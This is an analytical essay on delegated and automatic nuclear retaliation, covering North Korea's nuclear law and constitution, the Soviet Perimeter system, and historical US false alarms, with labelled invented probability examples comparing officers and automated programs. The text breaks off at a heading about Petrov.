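North Korea's law on nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use. If an attack endangers the nuclear command and control system, the law provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the translation in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

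In May 2026 several news outlets reported this as a new rule, but the sentence quoted in Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* is nearly identical to the one from 2022. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* places the sentence in Article 3 of the nuclear policy law rather than in the constitution.

North Korea revised its constitution in 2026. Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and provides that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The translated article does not provide for automatic launch. South Korea released the revised constitution in May. *North Korea posts text of revised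 constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published the full text on 10 November, confirming the changes already reported.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, calls this North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) instead treats the article as publishing a plan, already present in the 2022 law, for what to do in a war or if the leadership is attacked. They differ because the 2022 clause is ambiguous. If "automatically" meant that officers would act on standing orders once command was in danger, North Korea had already described a form of delegation.

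The more likely meaning is a standing order to people, though outsiders cannot rule out a machine. There is no public evidence of a North Korean computer that can launch missiles by itself. Military units ordinarily carry out an "operation plan", and the new constitution names an organisation that could receive Kim's authority. Many North Korean missiles are also on mobile launchers, which need crews to move them and prepare them for firing. Burr uses "automatic" even for the old Furtherance response, which generals would have ordered.

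A standing order could leave the officers who launch with no more discretion than a Minuteman crew checking codes, but whoever declares that command is in danger would have a great deal, because the published North Korean clause does not define "danger". Under Eisenhower's order to Strategic Air Command, the general could retaliate for a strike on the United States only if the nuclear attack had been authenticated and the president could not be reached. The North Korean clause requires neither condition. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker could be enough, even if Kim had survived and could still be reached.

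## Perimeter, the Soviet system that passed the decision to duty officers

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Westerners often call it the Dead Hand. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build it and explained it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 Wired article. He said that equipment checked whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were out of contact, and officers in a bunker then decided whether to launch.

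People use the name Perimeter in two senses. Yarynich and Thompson used it for the whole arrangement, from activation to launch. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses it only for the rockets that carry launch orders, which he counts as one of many communication channels. He treats the rules about who may give those orders as part of the wider command system. Some of the argument over whether Perimeter is automatic comes from this difference.

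### The steps from activation to launch

As Yarynich described it to Thompson, the system worked through a series of conditions:

1. Senior leaders activate the system in a crisis. People decide this. In Podvig's terms, they issue the preliminary command, which prepares the system to pass on a launch order.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. A machine decides whether the readings amount to an attack.
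3. If they do, the equipment checks for a working link to the General Staff. If it finds one, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably still alive. A machine decides this too.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the crew on duty in a protected bunker. The transfer is automatic, although the leaders accepted it in advance when they activated the system.
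5. The crew decides whether to fire the command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads. People decide this.
6. The command missiles fly over the country and radio launch orders to whatever forces have survived. From here on machines can do everything, at least for missiles in silos.

The leaders therefore give the crew advance permission to launch and the means to do so, but both depend on two conditions that only the equipment checks: whether the country has suffered a nuclear attack and whether its commanders have gone silent. If both conditions are met, the crew decides whether to retaliate.

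*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's 2001 book on the Russian arsenal, gives almost the same conditions. The leader must have given preliminary authorization, sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the equipment must confirm that contact with the supreme commander, meaning the political leader, has been lost. Yarynich referred instead to lost contact with the General Staff. In the chapter's version, a General Staff command centre or reserve centre that outlived the leader could launch with its own codes.

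### Rockets that carry orders

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the command missiles on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile took off and, once within radio range of Kazakhstan, relayed the order to an SS-18, a large silo-based missile, which launched and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

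In a war, a command missile would broadcast for an estimated 20 to 50 minutes, according to Podvig's book. The Soviet Union later added mobile versions. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) lists two, Gorn and Sirena, and a successor, Sirena-M, that Russia planned to have by 2025. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian opposition figure, drew on a joint press investigation published the same week as his article.

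The American equivalent, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, used rockets carrying transmitters and remained in service until 1991. The rockets broadcast a recorded message to bomber, submarine and missile crews, who still had to check it and carry it out, whereas the Soviet rockets could bypass the crews of silo-based missiles. The United States also did not connect its rockets to explosion sensors and a rule for passing authority to a bunker, though some American writers have since proposed a similar system.

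### Did a person make the final decision?

Blair's 1993 New York Times article made the system public and described it as almost wholly automatic. Once the General Staff had sent its activating message, electronic devices would detect the break in communications and any nearby nuclear explosions. They would then assemble a launch order with unlock codes and send it to the command missiles, which would launch automatically. A small team had to be present only "to carry out certain mechanical procedures." The Independent reported the next day that Boris Yeltsin might have inherited a "Doomsday machine".

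Yarynich had been Blair's source, according to Khodorkovsky, but he disagreed with this account. He replied in the same newspaper early in 1994 with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", arguing that the command missiles did pass on orders for other missiles to execute automatically, but that people in a protected command post made the final decision. Both men put a small team in the bunker, but they differed over whether it had a real choice or only carried out a procedure.

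Later writers mostly follow Yarynich, so their accounts do not independently confirm his. In *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, the American journalist David Hoffman also writes that the system left the last step to duty officers, but he too relied on Yarynich. Podvig admits in his chapter that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and he draws mainly on work by Blair and Yarynich. Yarynich also wrote a book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, and Dill (2015) reports in *C3* that her colleagues put it online from a copy Blair had lent them. Much of the public record thus goes back to one well-placed officer, who may have wanted his former service to look responsible.

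The best independent evidence that the Soviet Union was not running a fully automatic system is a Soviet document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notify the adversary. Belyakov would have had no reason to complain if such a system were already running, and he was not writing to reassure foreigners.

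Perimeter's designers had earlier considered an automatic version. According to Podvig's chapter, a leader could have activated it at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would then have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The leader could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, and retaliation would have gone ahead if the leader had been killed. The planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop the process once it had started.

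It is less clear whether the equipment could have run without the crew. The chapter concludes that the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in a configuration that let the command missiles launch automatically. Podvig now writes that an automatic mode existed in the 1980s but was not in use. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the hardware could have launched the command missiles without the crew, but the military chose not to allow it. If so, the human decision was an operating rule that a later government could change.

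Other descriptions do little to settle whether Perimeter needed a human to launch. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, thought a set of interviews raised only the possibility that it needed none. A paper from the think tank RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without "real-time commands from national leadership", but that would also be true if a colonel in a bunker gave the order. The headline of Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, calls Perimeter an AI, but the logic Yarynich described is a short checklist.

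### What the duty officer could know

Yarynich stressed that the crew *can* launch at the end of the sequence, not that it must. If this is right, Perimeter's crew has discretion that a Minuteman crew lacks, because an officer could hold fire without disobeying orders. But the crew's orders are secret, so this rests on Yarynich's word.

The officer would have little information. He would know that the leaders had activated the system, that the sensors had registered explosions and that communications were down. He might feel the ground shake. Any reason to doubt the sensors would have to come from another source, but he receives authority only when his links to the General Staff have failed. A British submarine commander can spend days listening for Radio 4, but public accounts of Perimeter mention no comparable check and do not specify how long the crew could wait.

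Podvig doubts that the human step adds much if the crew's job is to issue an order once certain conditions are met. He asks whether it matters if an operator turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the circuit. Khodorkovsky thinks it matters a great deal, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again.

Podvig himself gives some evidence for Khodorkovsky's side. In the 1970s the missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. But those officers had working communications, and a preliminary command does not launch anything. A Perimeter crew would find doubt harder to sustain, because it would be deciding after a crisis serious enough for the leaders to activate the system, with instruments showing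 explosions and nobody to call.

An officer might also believe the attack was real and still decline to launch, since retaliation could no longer save anyone in his own country. Yarynich, who had helped build the system, could not say what he himself would do. Every earlier step in the system exists to bring the decision to such an officer. His refusal would prevent a nuclear war if the alarm were false, but after a real attack it would mean the system had failed to retaliate as its builders intended.

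One officer's refusal might not prevent a launch. Podvig describes a network of reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft, and several might have authority at once. If any one post could issue the order, a crew that correctly suspected a false alarm could not stop another crew from launching. Having several posts also makes retaliation after a real attack more likely. How far the Soviet Union guarded against a mistaken launch by one crew, for instance by requiring two posts to agree, is not public.

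### The claim that Perimeter restrained its own side

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Smith quotes Thompson as saying that its designers meant it "to keep an overeager Soviet military or civilian leader from launching prematurely".

Suppose that radar shows what may be incoming missiles and Soviet leaders have ten minutes to respond. If they wait and the attack is real, they may die before they can retaliate. If they launch and the warning is false, they have started a nuclear war. Perimeter lets them activate the system and wait. They can switch it off if no warheads arrive, and the bunker crew can still retaliate if the leaders are killed. The leaders therefore no longer need to launch on an unclear warning just to ensure that the Soviet Union can retaliate.

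This only works if the leaders believe that enough weapons would survive, that orders from the command missiles would reach them and that the crew would launch. The bunker officer's freedom to decline is a safeguard, but the more of it he has, the less certain retaliation becomes and the more reason a frightened leader has to launch while he still can. A fully automatic system would have made retaliation more certain, but planners had rejected one as too dangerous.

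The argument also assumes that leaders want to launch early mainly because they fear losing the chance to retaliate. They might instead hope to destroy enemy weapons before they are used. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, from Russian Defense Policy, relays an Interfax report on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces. Yesin suggested that Russia might have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe. According to the same report, Russia had modernised Perimeter, so Yesin evidently did not think a better Perimeter removed the pressure to strike first.

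Activating Perimeter carries some risk. While the system is on, false signs of an attack could leave the crew to decide whether to launch. Podvig's chapter also warns that putting forces on high alert can look like a willingness to use them, and an adversary who detected Perimeter's activation might misread it the same way.

Whether Soviet leaders needed this restraint depends on what they planned to do without it. If they already meant to ride out an attack, as Podvig now holds, Perimeter was valuable mainly because it made that plan workable. But his 2001 chapter named launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine, and a leader who expected to launch on warning had much more to gain from a reason to wait. Perimeter could plausibly have provided that restraint, but the claim that the Soviet Union built it for that purpose depends largely on what its builders said years later.

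### Secrecy and its cost

The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, but according to Blair the test looked unremarkable. Khodorkovsky dates the system's entry into service to January 1985, so it had been running for more than eight years when Blair described it publicly.

If Perimeter was meant to deter, keeping it secret defeated that purpose. An American planner considering a decapitation attack would have underestimated the risk of retaliation. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had made the same point in 1964, when its Soviet doomsday machine failed to deter because nobody had announced it. Belyakov's proposal dealt with the problem by requiring the leadership to notify the adversary.

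Thompson's article attributed Soviet silence about Perimeter partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable it. That fear was reasonable, since a few radio stations and command missiles would have been obvious targets. The restraint argument offers another explanation, because a system meant to calm Soviet leaders works even if only they know about it. Secrecy may also have weakened deterrence less than it seems, because American planners could never be sure that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent every missile launch, with or without Perimeter.

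Secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing, even after the Cold War, whether the system was safe or even still existed. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) could report only that experts thought it might still exist.

### Perimeter today

Russia still has the system and has been improving it. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be ...". Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Russian outlet Dossier Center, uses procurement records to trace thousands of orders between 2018 and 2024 for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The orders included enough steel for three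 Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.

Danwatch calls this a reactivation and writes that analysts had long believed the site was dormant. Podvig rejects that, and the evidence favours him. The Dossier Center found a photograph of a poster with the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, construction began in 1982 on a site whose rock lets radio signals through, and work has continued to the present. The purchases show that Russia greatly enlarged the bunker, but not how the decision to launch would be made.

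For that, the newest evidence comes from retired officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises what they have published:

- In 2022 Major General Viktor Khalin, who had worked on Perimeter's development and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component, wrote that its automation system was about to enter trial service at Object 1335.
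- In 2025 Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023.
- In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

Khalin has also written that the upgraded system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky explains that a person makes the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode retaliation can go ahead without that decision once leaders have switched the system on and the programmed conditions are met. If Khalin is right, Russia now has the equipment to retaliate without any decision by the bunker crew.

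He did not write that Russia keeps the system in that mode or would choose it in a crisis. Esina (2026), *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, calls Perimeter a system of automatic retaliation, but the article reports the foreign journalists' findings and does not describe how the system operates. At most, the public evidence supports the conclusion that a Russian leader could probably take the decision away from the bunker crew in advance.

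Podvig is less worried about this than about automation at an earlier stage. In both Russia and the United States, machines already do much of the assessment of early-warning data. Russia's leaders use that assessment when deciding whether to issue the preliminary command. A leader who accepts it without question moves the forces one step closer to launch before any officer in the bunker has a decision to make.

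## Telling a real attack from a broken line, with worked numbers

An officer in a bunker like Perimeter's, or a program that replaced the officer, would have to determine whether lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions mean that the country is under attack. The simplest rule is to assume an attack whenever both appear together, but that is sensible only if they rarely appear together by accident. Three American episodes show how accidents can produce these signs without an attack.

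### November 1961: every line through one relay station

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, lights on a board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha indicated a fault at the radar stations that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. The officers on duty knew that an attacker might well destroy those stations first. They tried to check with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs that assesses missile warnings, but those lines were dead too.

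Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, writes that either an attack or an equipment failure could explain the loss of contact, but both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike, and the duplicated circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. General Thomas Power, who ran the command, ordered every bomber on alert to move to the runway and be ready to take off before he knew the cause. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes.

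The silent radars and the dead telephone lines had one cause, although they looked like two separate signs. The Air Force had rejected a plan to send the radar data straight to Omaha, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*. Strategic Air Command therefore received the data through NORAD in Colorado, and a break in the lines from there cut off both the data and the people who could have explained why it was missing. The several lines all ran through one relay station, where the trouble occurred.

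Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one fault that produces several apparently separate signs or errors at once. The fault remains unclear because the Pentagon would not publish the details. Alan Phillips's list of nuclear mishaps, compiled for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, attributes it to an overheated motor. The list follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where accounts conflict. Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) attributes the fault to a telephone technician.

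The rule "contact lost and explosions detected" would not have led to a launch that night, since nothing had exploded. But the officers in Omaha had no nationwide explosion detector to confirm this. NORAD's official history for late 1962 dates the first such detector to 1 September 1962. A looser rule, which counted a silent radar station as destroyed, would have led to a launch within minutes.

### November 1965: two red lights in a blackout

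The new detector, the Bomb Alarm System, covered about 100 likely targets. The telegraph company Western Union mounted three sensors around each target, on poles or roofs, spaced evenly on a circle with a radius of eleven miles. The sensors were designed to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion, a very short pulse of light followed by a slower one.

The designers took care that a broken line would not look like an explosion. Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) explains that a working sensor sent a steady tone, shown as a green light at the command posts. If the tone stopped, the light turned yellow. It turned red only if the sensor registered a double flash and sent a particular sequence of two other tones. The three sensors around each target also reported through different control stations, so the loss of one station would not hide an explosion.

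According to a paper from around 1960 that the National Security Archive has published, officials thought that until the Arctic radars were ready, only the bomb alarm could give definitive information about nuclear detonations.

In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. Every alarm in the area should have turned yellow, but according to Phillips's list, circuit errors turned two alarms in different cities red. The display might have looked the same if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout, and the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert.

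The military apparently did not. Time's *The Northeast* describes officers in the Pentagon's command centre learning that eight major bases had suddenly switched to backup power. They checked their links to Strategic Air Command and NORAD and found both intact. NORAD reported nothing hostile in the sky. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's displays showed the two red lights.

The blackout had met the rule's explosion condition in two cities at once. Whether it also met the lost-contact condition depends on how the program defined lost contact. A program that checked for a working link to the main headquarters, as Yarynich says Perimeter's equipment did, would not have launched, but one that counted a region full of dead sensors as lost contact might have.

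The sensors seem to have worked. They had correctly reported a nuclear test in Nevada, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* notes that lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not set them off. The false readings came from the circuits that carried their signals. An engineer who judged the whole system by the sensors' low false-alarm rate would have badly underestimated how often it could give false alarms.

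### October 2010: fifty missiles and one circuit card

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 Minuteman missiles in one squadron for about 45 minutes. The crews received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, and personnel hurried to the silos to make sure nobody had broken in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) reports that they had to go in person because the intrusion alarms were offline too. Like the officers in Omaha in 1961, the crews lacked the information they most needed to work out why they had lost contact. Inspecting all the sites took several hours, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010).

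The squadron's five launch centres share a network and take turns to check on the missiles. One centre had started to transmit out of turn, and the messages blocked one another. The crews restored contact by isolating the faulty centre. Investigators traced the problem to a circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch out of its slot, although early reports had attributed it to a power failure. The investigators also found that the same thing had happened in 1998 (Burns, 2013, *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*).

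The rule would not have led to a launch, because nobody reported an explosion alarm and the crews had lost contact with their missiles, not with their commanders. But the episode shows that an officer who treated each lost missile as a separate piece of evidence could badly overestimate the chance of an attack.

John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, said he had lost contact with an individual missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts of 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*. That is about one shift in a hundred. Suppose, generously, that each missile has a 1 percent chance of losing contact on a given day. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all 50 on the same day would be 1 in 10^100. An officer who believed that figure would have to conclude that somebody had attacked, when the actual cause was a badly fitted card.

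A carefully written version of the rule, with "contact" meaning contact with the national command, would probably not have triggered a launch in any of the three episodes. But in 1965 only one of its two conditions would have prevented a launch, since the other had already failed. Three episodes also can't give a failure rate. People remember them because something went wrong, and much less is known about similar faults on the Soviet side.

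### The chance of an attack, in invented numbers

The officers in Omaha had to choose between two explanations that both seemed unlikely. One way to compare them is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. It requires estimates of how likely an attack was before the signs appeared, and how likely the signs were with and without an attack.

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 1,000. If there is an attack, the officer loses contact with probability 0.9, and the explosion alarm goes off with probability 0.95. If there is no attack, the officer loses contact with probability 0.01, and the alarm goes off with probability 0.001. The table applies these figures to a million occasions.

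| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Contact lost | 900 | 9,990 |
| Contact lost and alarm, if the signs are independent | 855 | 10 |
| Contact lost and alarm, if one power failure can cause both | 855 | 1,998 |

Lost contact alone is weak evidence of an attack. It happens on 10,890 occasions, and only 900 of them, or about 8 percent, are attacks. If lost contact and the alarm are independent signs, they occur together on 865 occasions, and 855 of those are attacks. The chance of an attack when both appear is therefore about 99 percent.

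In the last row, the two false signs are no longer independent. One power failure can both cut the line and trip the alarm, so a false alarm follows a false loss of contact 20 percent of the time. Both signs appear on 2,853 occasions, of which still only 855 are attacks. The chance of an attack is therefore about 30 percent, and an officer who launched would start a nuclear war by mistake about 70 percent of the time.

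The officer sees a dead line and a red light whether the two signs are independent or share a power supply, but the red light is much stronger evidence of an attack when they are independent. It is then 950 times as likely to come on in an attack as in an innocent loss of contact, compared with less than five times as likely when the power supply is shared.

To be 90 percent sure of an attack in this example, designers would have to cut the share of innocent outages that set off a false alarm from 20 percent to at most about 1 percent. Engineers would need to see about 300 innocent outages without a false alarm before they could claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent. Large blackouts are rare, and two alarms failed during the one in 1965.

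The result also depends on the estimated chance of an attack before the signs appear. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, which may be closer to an ordinary day, both signs together raise it to only 46 percent if they are independent, and to less than 0.5 percent if they share a cause. If it is 1 in 10, as someone might think in a severe crisis, both signs raise it to 98 percent even if they share a cause.

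This is an argument for switching on a system like Perimeter only in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. But nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war on a particular night, and the crisis will affect the people estimating it. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, expects officers to be less ready to blame a computer error when tension is high. An officer can at least revise the estimate as news comes in, while a program with a fixed rule effectively keeps the one made by its designers, or by leaders when they switched it on.

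Borning also writes that on 5 October 1960 the warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, when the radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave. Wainstein and colleagues describe a calmer event, in which the system predicted no impact points and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. On either account, a calculated probability takes into account only the explanations that people included in the calculation.

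Borning makes a similar complaint about the physicist Richard Garwin, who proposed a way to launch about 50 missiles under attack. Garwin calculated the chance that random signals would match the secret launch code. He found that even with a thousand random signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it "most misleading" because it ignores everything else that might go wrong.

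### Fifty sites or one program

So far we have considered what one officer or one program should conclude. A country that relies on officers would probably have many of them at many sites, and each would add another chance of a wrong conclusion.

A second invented example has 500 missiles. In one arrangement, a single program controls them all and has a 1 percent chance, over some period, of launching the whole force by mistake. In the other, officers at 50 sites control ten missiles each. Each site has a 1 percent chance of a false launch, meaning a retaliatory launch when no nuclear attack has taken place, and the sites make their mistakes independently.

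The chance that all 50 sites hold fire is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 60.5 percent. The chance that at least one site launches is therefore 39.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for the program. Yet the expected number of missiles launched by mistake is five in both cases, since 1 percent of the program's 500 missiles equals 1 percent of ten missiles at each of 50 sites.

A mistake by the automated program would launch all 500 missiles, while a mistake by officers would most likely launch only the ten at one site. The chance of officers at all 50 sites making that mistake together is practically zero.

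Which is worse depends on what the victim does next. If the victim would answer any nuclear strike with everything it has, ten missiles are almost as bad as 500, and the program is much safer. If the two governments could talk and stop after ten missiles, the sites look better. The first possibility is hard to dismiss, since the victim would have only minutes to work out whether more missiles were on the way. On these numbers, the case for many independent officers is weaker than it first appears. But the numbers are based on the assumption that an officer and a program are equally likely to be wrong, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

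Requiring two sites to agree, much as a Minuteman launch needs a second vote, cuts the chance of a false launch from 39.5 percent to 8.9 percent. If only the sites that voted to launch then fire, the expected number of missiles launched falls from five to about two. If any two votes released the entire force, the expected number would instead rise to about 45, because each mistaken pair would launch all 500 missiles.

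The rule also makes retaliation less certain. Suppose a real attack leaves five sites, each 70 percent likely to launch. The chance that at least one launches is 99.8 percent, and the chance that at least two do is 96.9 percent. That seems a small reduction in exchange for avoiding most false launches, but it grows quickly as fewer sites survive. With two survivors, the rule lowers the chance of retaliation from 91 percent to 49 percent, and a lone survivor could not retaliate at all. The sites must also communicate to confirm that they agree, but an attack may have cut their lines.

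### When every officer sees the same screen

The protection from a second vote depends on the sites making their mistakes separately. Officers who rely on the same false display do not.

Suppose there are still 50 sites, each with a 1 percent chance of a false launch, but the mistakes now share a cause. There is a 10 percent chance that a false display of an attack appears at every site at once, and each site then has a 10 percent chance of treating it as real. The probability that at least one site launches is 9.9 percent. Requiring two sites to agree lowers this only to 9.7 percent, because when the false display appears, an average of five sites treat it as real.

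| Invented arrangement | Chance of a false launch | Expected missiles launched |
|---|---|---|
| One program controls all 500 missiles | 1% | 5 |
| 50 independent sites | 39.5% | 5 |
| 50 independent sites, two must agree | 8.9% | 1.9 |
| 50 sites with a shared display | 9.9% | 5 |
| 50 sites with a shared display, two must agree | 9.7% | 5 |

Requiring 26 of the 50 sites to agree would make a false launch caused by the shared display extremely unlikely. But if only five sites survived a real attack, they could not meet that threshold, and there would be no retaliation.

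On 9 November 1979, a test tape of a simulated attack ran on a NORAD computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Displays at four American command centres showed the same large Soviet attack. Their agreement did not confirm the attack, because all four displays had the same source. The warning reached President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone the president when he learned it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

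The false alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognise. The display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, then more, then none, then an attack by land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But when officers called NORAD, its staff had no sign of a launch. The numbers followed no logical pattern. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives the example of two missiles, then zero, then 200. The command posts were also receiving different information. The officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

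Borning explains that NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts filler messages, which had the same form as a real attack warning but gave the number of missiles as zero. A chip in the computer that sent them failed and began to fill in random digits, and the system had none of the standard checks for corrupted messages.

In a way, the officers were lucky that the digits were random. If the chip had inserted one plausible number into every message, the displays would have agreed with each other and made sense. The officers would then have lost two of their three reasons for doubt, leaving only the telephone call to NORAD to expose the error.

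### What waiting or a separate channel adds

In each of these cases, people learned the truth by waiting for the fault to clear or by checking with a source the fault had not affected. The first invented example can show roughly how much each method helps. In that example, the officer had a dead line, a red light and a suspect power supply, and there was a 30 percent chance that the attack was real.

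Suppose the officer can wait an hour. Technicians repair 80 percent of innocent breaks within that time, while contact returns that quickly in only 2 percent of real attacks. The chance of an attack falls to about 1 percent if the line comes back within the hour and rises to 68 percent if it doesn't.

A long silence is useful evidence of an attack but not enough to justify a launch, and its strength depends on how long innocent breaks usually last. In 1961, waiting four minutes would have been almost long enough for the break to end. In 2010 the crews needed about 45 minutes. After the 1965 blackout a large part of midtown Manhattan had no power for twelve hours, so an officer who took an hour's silence as proof of an attack would have been wrong.

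A separate channel can be quicker. Suppose the officer also has a radio link to a distant headquarters, with its own power supply. It goes silent in 95 percent of attacks and 5 percent of the time otherwise. If someone answers, the chance of an attack falls from 30 percent to about 2 percent. If nobody does, it rises to 89 percent. But if the radio instead shares the failed power supply, and so is silent 90 percent of the time even when there is no attack, its silence is a third sign of attack that raises the chance only to 31 percent.

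For this reason, when Borning was writing, the United States looked for confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as radar after a satellite warning. Borning thought the two were very unlikely to give false alarms at the same time in normal circumstances. A program could apply the same test, but officers may be better at finding a way to check that nobody planned for, such as telephoning someone who would probably be dead if the warning were true.

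Both methods take time, and how much time a force has depends on its weapons. In 1961 Power could respond at once because moving bombers to a runway committed him to nothing. Even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and Fryklund reports that commanders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. A missile crew has no such intermediate step, because nobody can recall a missile after launch.

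Adding more channels does not always help. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, who wrote that "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm". A rule that requires every sensor to agree may therefore prevent retaliation after a real attack, while under a rule that accepts partial agreement, a few faults may cause a false launch. Carter also warned that too many extra sensors could make both errors more likely, because they add conflicting reports and complicate the system that combines them. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* adds that each new precaution can give operators false confidence.

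The radar station at Thule shows how a safeguard can become a common cause of failure. According to Phillips's list, during the 1961 alert the crew of a B-52 already in the air near Thule radioed the station and reported that no attack had taken place. By 1968 NORAD had three ways to learn whether the station was intact: a direct radio link, a bomb alarm, and a B-52 flying nearby that could relay messages.

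On 21 January 1968 the B-52 on that duty caught fire. Its crew bailed out, and the empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away with its nuclear weapons on board. The conventional explosives in the weapons went off without setting off a nuclear explosion, though the safety design of the time could not guarantee that outcome. A nuclear explosion would have silenced the radio link and the bomber together and turned the bomb alarm red. All three channels would have been working as designed, and the alarm would have correctly indicated a nuclear explosion, even though nobody had attacked.

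## What officers have done when the judgement fell to them

The invented examples gave an officer and a program the same error rate. Real officers might do better or worse, and they could fail in three ways. They could launch with neither an order nor an honest belief that the country has suffered a nuclear attack. They could launch because they mistakenly believe it has. Or they could decline to launch after a real attack.

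As far as outsiders know, nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile without cause, so the evidence on that risk concerns screening and discipline. A few Cold War episodes provide evidence on the risk of officers launching because of a mistaken belief, though people who were there dispute some of them. No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so the evidence on whether officers would decline to launch after one comes from training and from experiments with people who knew that nothing would explode.

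### Petrov and the five missiles

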